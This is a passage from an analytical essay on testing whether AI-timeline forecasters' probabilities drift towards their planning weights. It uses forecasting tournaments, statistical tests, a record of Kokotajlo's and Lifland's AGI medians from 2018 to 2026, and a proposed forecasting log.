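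This is reassuring about deference cascades, at least when people write down their own forecasts first, but less so about the all-things-considered probability. Suppose an expert says 10%, a superforecaster says 1%, and each thinks the other is about as well informed as herself. Both should move to somewhere in between. If neither moves, their final numbers are still independent impressions, unless each has good reason to think the other mistaken. A forecaster who follows the convention of reporting both an independent impression and an all-things-considered probability might then publish the same number twice.

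The tournament also asked participants to predict one another's views. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. If most participants gave low probabilities, anyone who did so could predict well by assuming that the others agreed. This is a simpler explanation than that good judges worry less, though that is also possible.

None of these numbers was a planning weight, so the tournament can't show whether high stakes raised the experts' probabilities. Outcomes won't settle that soon either. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit this subject badly, because the stakes are extreme, feedback on accuracy is slow, and good short-term proxies for the long-term questions are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that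 most forecasts of existential risk for 2030 were very low. The absence of a catastrophe by then will therefore do little to show which side was more accurate. The institute does hope to learn whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold systematically different views about the long run.

### Varying the form itself

All of this evidence comes from asking people for a probability in the usual way. None of the experiments above compared people who reported only a probability with people who also reported a planning weight, so none of them tests whether reporting the weight separately keeps the stakes from affecting the probability.

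The orchard scenario would be a good way to test whether a separate question about action reduces this distortion. Half the participants could answer as before, and the other half could also say, in a second box, how strongly the farmer should act on the danger. If severity raised estimates by three points in the first group and not at all in the second, the extra box would have kept concern about severity out of the estimates. The spread of answers in Harris's studies suggests that an experiment would need about 900 people to detect a difference of that size reliably, more than three times as many as took part in the largest of those studies.

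Researchers could run a version with AI forecasts without waiting for the predicted AI to arrive. If they assigned forecasters to the two forms at random, the groups' beliefs would be about the same on average, so any sizeable gap between their probabilities would come from the form. The gap would not show which group was nearer the truth. Forecasters with published figures might also repeat them on either form, so it would be better to use questions that the participants had never answered before.

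## Testing a forecaster's record for drift

Researchers could compare two reporting forms within a few weeks, but drift builds up over years, so detecting it requires a record of a forecaster's statements at many dates. If that record includes both credences and planning weights, a reader can check whether the credences have been moving towards the weights.

### Whether the gap predicts the change

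A *coherent* forecaster, whose credences follow the rules of probability, can't expect them to rise on average. Carlsmith applied this rule to people who expect to worry much more about AI once they see powerful systems up close. He argued that they should worry accordingly now.

The rule covers everything she already knows, and she knows her own planning weight. Let pₜ be her credence in early arrival at one date, wₜ her planning weight on it, and pₜ₊₁ her credence at the next date. A reader can fit the regression

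pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = α + β(wₜ − pₜ) + error

to a series of such dates. For a coherent forecaster, the expected value of β is zero, because a gap she knew about in advance can't tell anyone which way she will move. If her credence drifts towards her planning weight, β is above zero.

The forecaster in the worked example has a credence of 20% and a planning weight of 48%. If she reports a credence of 28% a year later, she has closed 8 points of the 28-point gap, or 29%. If the leverages are unchanged and middle and late arrival keep the same ratio to each other, her planning weight has risen to 59%. If she then reports 35%, she has closed 7 points of the new 31-point gap, or 23%. The weight stays above the credence until both reach 100%, so drift has no natural stopping point before then.

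A positive β can have other causes. News may have favoured early arrival for a few years running. She may also have started with a mistaken view of how fast AI improves, which a whole field can share, and then updated correctly on every surprise. In that case, an outsider with a better starting view could have predicted which way her forecasts would move.

### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out another test, which needs only the credences. Evidence that moves a coherent forecaster should also make her more certain, on average. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Their identity is

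E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ(1 − pₜ) − pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)]

For a coherent forecaster, the expected squared change in the forecast, E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²], equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, E[pₜ(1 − pₜ) − pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)]. Multiplying out the second expression gives E[pₜ₊₁² − pₜ² − (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)]. The change in parentheses averages zero for a coherent forecaster, which leaves E[pₜ₊₁²] − pₜ². Since pₜ₊₁ averages pₜ, this is the expected squared change.

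A reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked whether uncertainty about when the automated coder would arrive should fall over the following year. AI Futures Project replied that it should fall in expectation, or else the forecasters were getting something wrong. But it could easily rise, because if arrival came to look later, the probability would spread over more years.

Suppose a forecaster gives early arrival 30%, then 40%, 50% and 60%. Each step adds 0.1² = 0.01 to her movement, for a total of 0.03. Her uncertainty rises from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, a reduction of −0.03. Movement therefore exceeds reduction by 0.06, whereas the expected difference under the identity is zero.

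That path is only weak evidence of drift. Suppose each quarter's news is equally likely to move her forecast up or down ten points. One coherent forecaster in eight will then rise three times in a row by chance. Another one in eight will fall three times to 0%, with the same movement of 0.03 and a reduction of 0.21. Over all eight possible paths, the difference between movement and reduction averages zero.

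Carlsmith's point about doubling implies that any single rise is limited evidence of drift. A coherent forecaster who starts at 30% has up to a 50% chance of reaching 60% at some point. A climb from 1% to 50% would be more suspicious, since a coherent forecaster who starts at 1% has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%.

Adding forecasters to a drift test helps less than it seems to, because they all respond to the same events. If ten people all go from 30% to 60% after reading the same news, the chance of that is still about one in eight, not one in eight to the tenth power. If events had gone differently, all ten forecasts might have fallen together.

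The identity can also be misleading when credences drift. For any single step, movement minus reduction equals (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)(1 − 2pₜ), which is positive for a rise from below 50% and negative for a rise from above it. A forecaster who drifts from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80% has a movement of 0.03 and a reduction of 0.09, so she seems to have moved too little. The identity is good at catching credences that jump around without settling, but the regression on the gap tests for drift more directly.

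### The medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo and Lifland have the fullest public record of this kind. In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a list of both men's median dates for AGI, going back to 2018, with the reasons they remembered. The last row of the table below applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in April in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Brackets mark figures for milestones other than AGI.

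| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (human–machine parity) | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (human-level AI) | |
| November 2020 | 2030 (point of no return) | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (transformative AI) |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 (transformative AI) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
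| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The largest move in Kokotajlo's column within a single year was from 2050 to 2030, during 2020, but the two figures are for different events. The earlier one is for human-level AI, and the later one is for the "point of no return". The list's figures for 2018 and early 2020 are rough medians, reconstructed from the 30% and then 40% he had given to human-level AI by 2040. That ten-point rise in credence moved the median by twenty years because he had spread his probability thinly over the later decades.

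Medians are hard to use in these tests even when the question stays the same, because a coherent forecaster can expect her median to move. The forecaster whose median was year 8, for example, gives an 80% chance that AI won't arrive in the first three years. If it doesn't, and she learns nothing else, her median becomes year 10, so she expects it to move later. Her credence that AI will arrive by the end of year 13 falls from 70% to 62.5% if AI hasn't come in the first three years and rises to 100% if it has, so its expected value stays at 70%.

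The record contains only two pairs of credences for a fixed date. Kokotajlo's by-2040 credence rose from 30% to 40%, a movement of 0.01 and a reduction of −0.03. Lifland's credence in transformative AI by 2036 rose from a little over 10% in 2021 to about 20% in July 2022, a movement of 0.01 and a reduction of about −0.07. Movement exceeds reduction in both cases, but that is true of every rise that starts and ends below 50%. Lifland also had a good reason to raise his credence, because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a general knowledge test.

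### Learning from company

Lifland's move in mid-2024 most resembles drift. His median went from 2038 to 2035. He writes that he forgets why, but that it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had discounted such people's views, on the grounds that AI safety attracts and selects for people who expect AI soon.

He may have had good reasons to move. Those people may have given him new arguments, or he may have learned that they knew more than he had assumed, which an all-things-considered forecast should take into account. But he had known for years that they expected AI soon, and hearing it more often isn't further evidence. A note written at the time might have shown which of these happened. He attributes his next move, to 2032 in December 2024, to early versions of the group's model, which gave earlier dates than he had expected,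 and to AI systems doing better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

The April 2026 update is a milder case. AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier for several reasons, and it gave a little weight to the fact that company researchers kept saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research was coming soon. Their persistence is some evidence, because they could have backed down as the date approached, but it is weaker evidence than their original prediction, which the group had already taken into account.

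### The year the dates moved later

If the forecasters' views drifted only towards early arrival, their medians would move earlier or stay the same. In 2025 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians both moved later. Kokotajlo's went from 2027 in January to 2028 in February, mainly because of Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gap between benchmark scores and real work. He suspected that slowing gains from larger training runs had made him receptive to it. By August, when he recommended Greenblatt's analysis after talking to him, his median was the end of 2029. By November he was saying "around 2030", because events were running slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November, after corrections to the model, evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and early results from the new model.

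Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in that year, so he had probably just spent more time imagining early arrival than ever before. If imagining a scenario raised his credence in it, his median should have moved earlier or at least stayed the same. It moved later, which is fair evidence against strong drift. Weak drift is still possible, because his median might have moved even later without it.

AI progress had not stalled either. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of software task AI could complete in METR's tests had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. But he had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, under which AI might have been completing eight-hour tasks by then. Forecasters should move their timelines later when progress is faster than before but slower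 than they expected, so a reader can't tell from the speed of AI progress alone which way an honest forecaster would have moved.

### The reversal in 2026

In April 2026 both medians moved about a year and a half earlier, partly because measurements of newer models had kept METR's trend on its fast course and partly because Kokotajlo changed a judgement. He had previously thought that AI would need to complete tasks lasting three years, with 80% reliability, before it could replace a company's programmers. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Drift could enter unnoticed through a choice like that. In August AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose parameters. They tried to choose them before seeing the results, although Lifland had seen the output of a simplified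 model before setting some of his.

The August update moved the dates slightly earlier, though some of that may reflect its new assumption of the fastest feasible pace.

METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. Within a week, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on one arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median, as Zvi quotes him, had been about 2030.

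Adding "2027" to the bottom of the table would mix milestones again, because a superhuman AI researcher is a lower bar than AGI, the milestone in the earlier rows. The group gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which puts their medians near the start of 2028, but Lifland's median had been 2035 in January.

This looks more like learning than drift, because the forecasters can name what they learned and had a record of how much it should surprise them. The group took METR's report to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The model with Kokotajlo's August settings had given that less than a 4% chance.

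Whether the evidence justified such a large change is a separate dispute. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on real work than these forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. If that is right, the forecasters misjudged the evidence, which is different from letting the value of their work raise their credence.

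Zvi complained that the update came months late, since people could have learned much of it from what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. If he is right, the update was predictable because it was slow. Slow updaters move several times in a row in whichever direction the news favours. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier in April and November. If the direction of each of the six moves had been decided by a coin toss, there would still be at most one reversal about 19% of the time.

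### What is missing from the record

Neither man recorded a planning weight. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* calls for plans that are robust to short timelines, and uses the choice of whether to go to law school to show why nobody can avoid acting on some forecast. It gives a probability that AI arrives during law school, but doesn't give the weight that the group's own plans put on early scenarios. Without that weight, nobody can calculate the gap between it and the credence, which drift would close. If a reader assumes that the weight on early arrival was always above the credence, the regression shows only whether the credence rose, and AI progress also affects the credence.

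There is also no comparison group. To tell drift from a response to news, a reader needs people who answered the same questions on the same dates but had little reason to plan around early arrival. Other AI forecasters would not be suitable. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also updated strongly towards shorter timelines on the same evidence, as did Christiano and Cotra. Mother Jones calls the field a small world and mentions that Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano.

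The closest comparison is Todd's (2026) review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a little. Most superforecasters don't plan their careers around AI, so if they too had to revise towards faster progress, the revisions of 2026 can be explained without appealing to stakes. But Todd's review covers how fast AI improved, not when each group expected AGI, so the AI Futures forecasters could have moved for the same good reasons as everyone else and then a little further.

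### A log that could settle it

A log that could detect drift would need entries from several people, including some with no stake in early arrival. At each date, every participant would write down:

1. Her credence that a precisely defined milestone will arrive by the end of each of three fixed years, such as 2028, 2030 and 2035, and any condition the forecast assumes. If the definition changes, she answers both versions on the day of the change.
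2. Her independent impression and her all-things-considered probability for each, so that a change in whom she trusts shows up separately.
3. Her leverage in each scenario, for a named kind of work, and the resulting planning weight.
4. What she has learned since the last entry, and how probable each item would have been if AI is coming early and if it is coming late. She writes this before she writes her new credence.
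5. How she has spent her time, and with whom.

The fourth item lets a checker tell a large honest update from an unexplained one. Suppose a forecaster gives early arrival 20% and says in advance that a result like METR's has a 15% chance of appearing if AI is coming early and a 1% chance otherwise. Her overall probability of seeing the result is then 3.8%, and if it appears, her credence in early arrival should rise to about 79%. An outsider who saw only the two credences might think she had panicked. The likelihoods need to be recorded in advance because a forecaster who wrote them afterwards could choose them to justify any credence.

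A forecaster should make entries every quarter on dates fixed in advance. AI Futures has aimed at quarterly updates, but its second-quarter update came out in August, and its November update followed a single dramatic report. If forecasters publish when something alarming happens, their records will overrepresent alarming news. Extra entries would do no harm if the drift test excluded them.

She should also answer the first item twice, about a week apart, without looking at her earlier answer, because stated credences are noisy. In the LessWrong discussion of *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after more thought and admitted that his views weren't very stable on reflection. This noise can look like drift. If a forecaster who normally says 20% happens to write 17%, the gap to a planning weight of 48% is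 three points wider than usual, and when she returns to 20% next quarter she seems to have moved towards the weight. A checker can avoid this by calculating the gap from one answer and the change from the other.

The checker should not work with the participants or have a position on when AI will arrive. Participants would send entries to the checker before publishing them, so that nobody could revise an old number. A separate reader would see the earlier credence and the list of evidence, but not the new credence or the planning weight, and would say how far the evidence ought to move that earlier credence. Subtracting that amount from the participant's actual change leaves the part that the evidence doesn't explain.

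The comparison group could include superforecasters with no plans that depend on AI, and funders or students whose leverage is greatest if AI comes late. Drift should push the students' credences towards late arrival and safety researchers' credences towards early arrival, whereas news that reaches both groups would move them the same way. The people compared should start from similar credences, because the same news moves someone at 50% by more percentage points than someone at 5%.

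The participants and the checker would agree on how to read the results before seeing any:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Credences in early arrival rise equally in all groups | Shared news, or a shared mistake at the start |
| Credences move towards planning weights, more than in the comparison group, and the evidence listed doesn't explain the difference | Drift |
| One quarter's changes predict the next quarter's, in every group | Slow updating |
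| Credences swing widely without uncertainty falling, and the swings are unrelated to the gap | Noise or overreaction |

Detecting a smaller drift takes a larger log. Suppose drift adds two points a quarter, as for the forecaster who went from 20% to 28% in a year, and suppose people's quarterly changes otherwise have a standard deviation of about five points once the common news is removed. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between groups at the 5% significance level then takes about 98 quarterly changes per group, or about 12 people per group for two years. For drift of one point a quarter, it takes about 50 people per group. The five-point figure is a guess, to be replaced by an estimate from the first year's entries. A single forecaster with no comparison group would need at least 12 years of entries to detect the larger drift.

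Keeping a log might change the forecasts. A forecaster who knows that a checker is looking for movement towards her planning weight may hold her credence still, or stay too close to her last entry when the evidence calls for a large move. Keeping entries private until the study ends would reduce the pressure to look consistent. The fixed dates also allow the forecasts to be scored. The 2028 question will have an answer by the end of that year, and a forecaster who froze her credence to look steady should score worse than one who followed the evidence.
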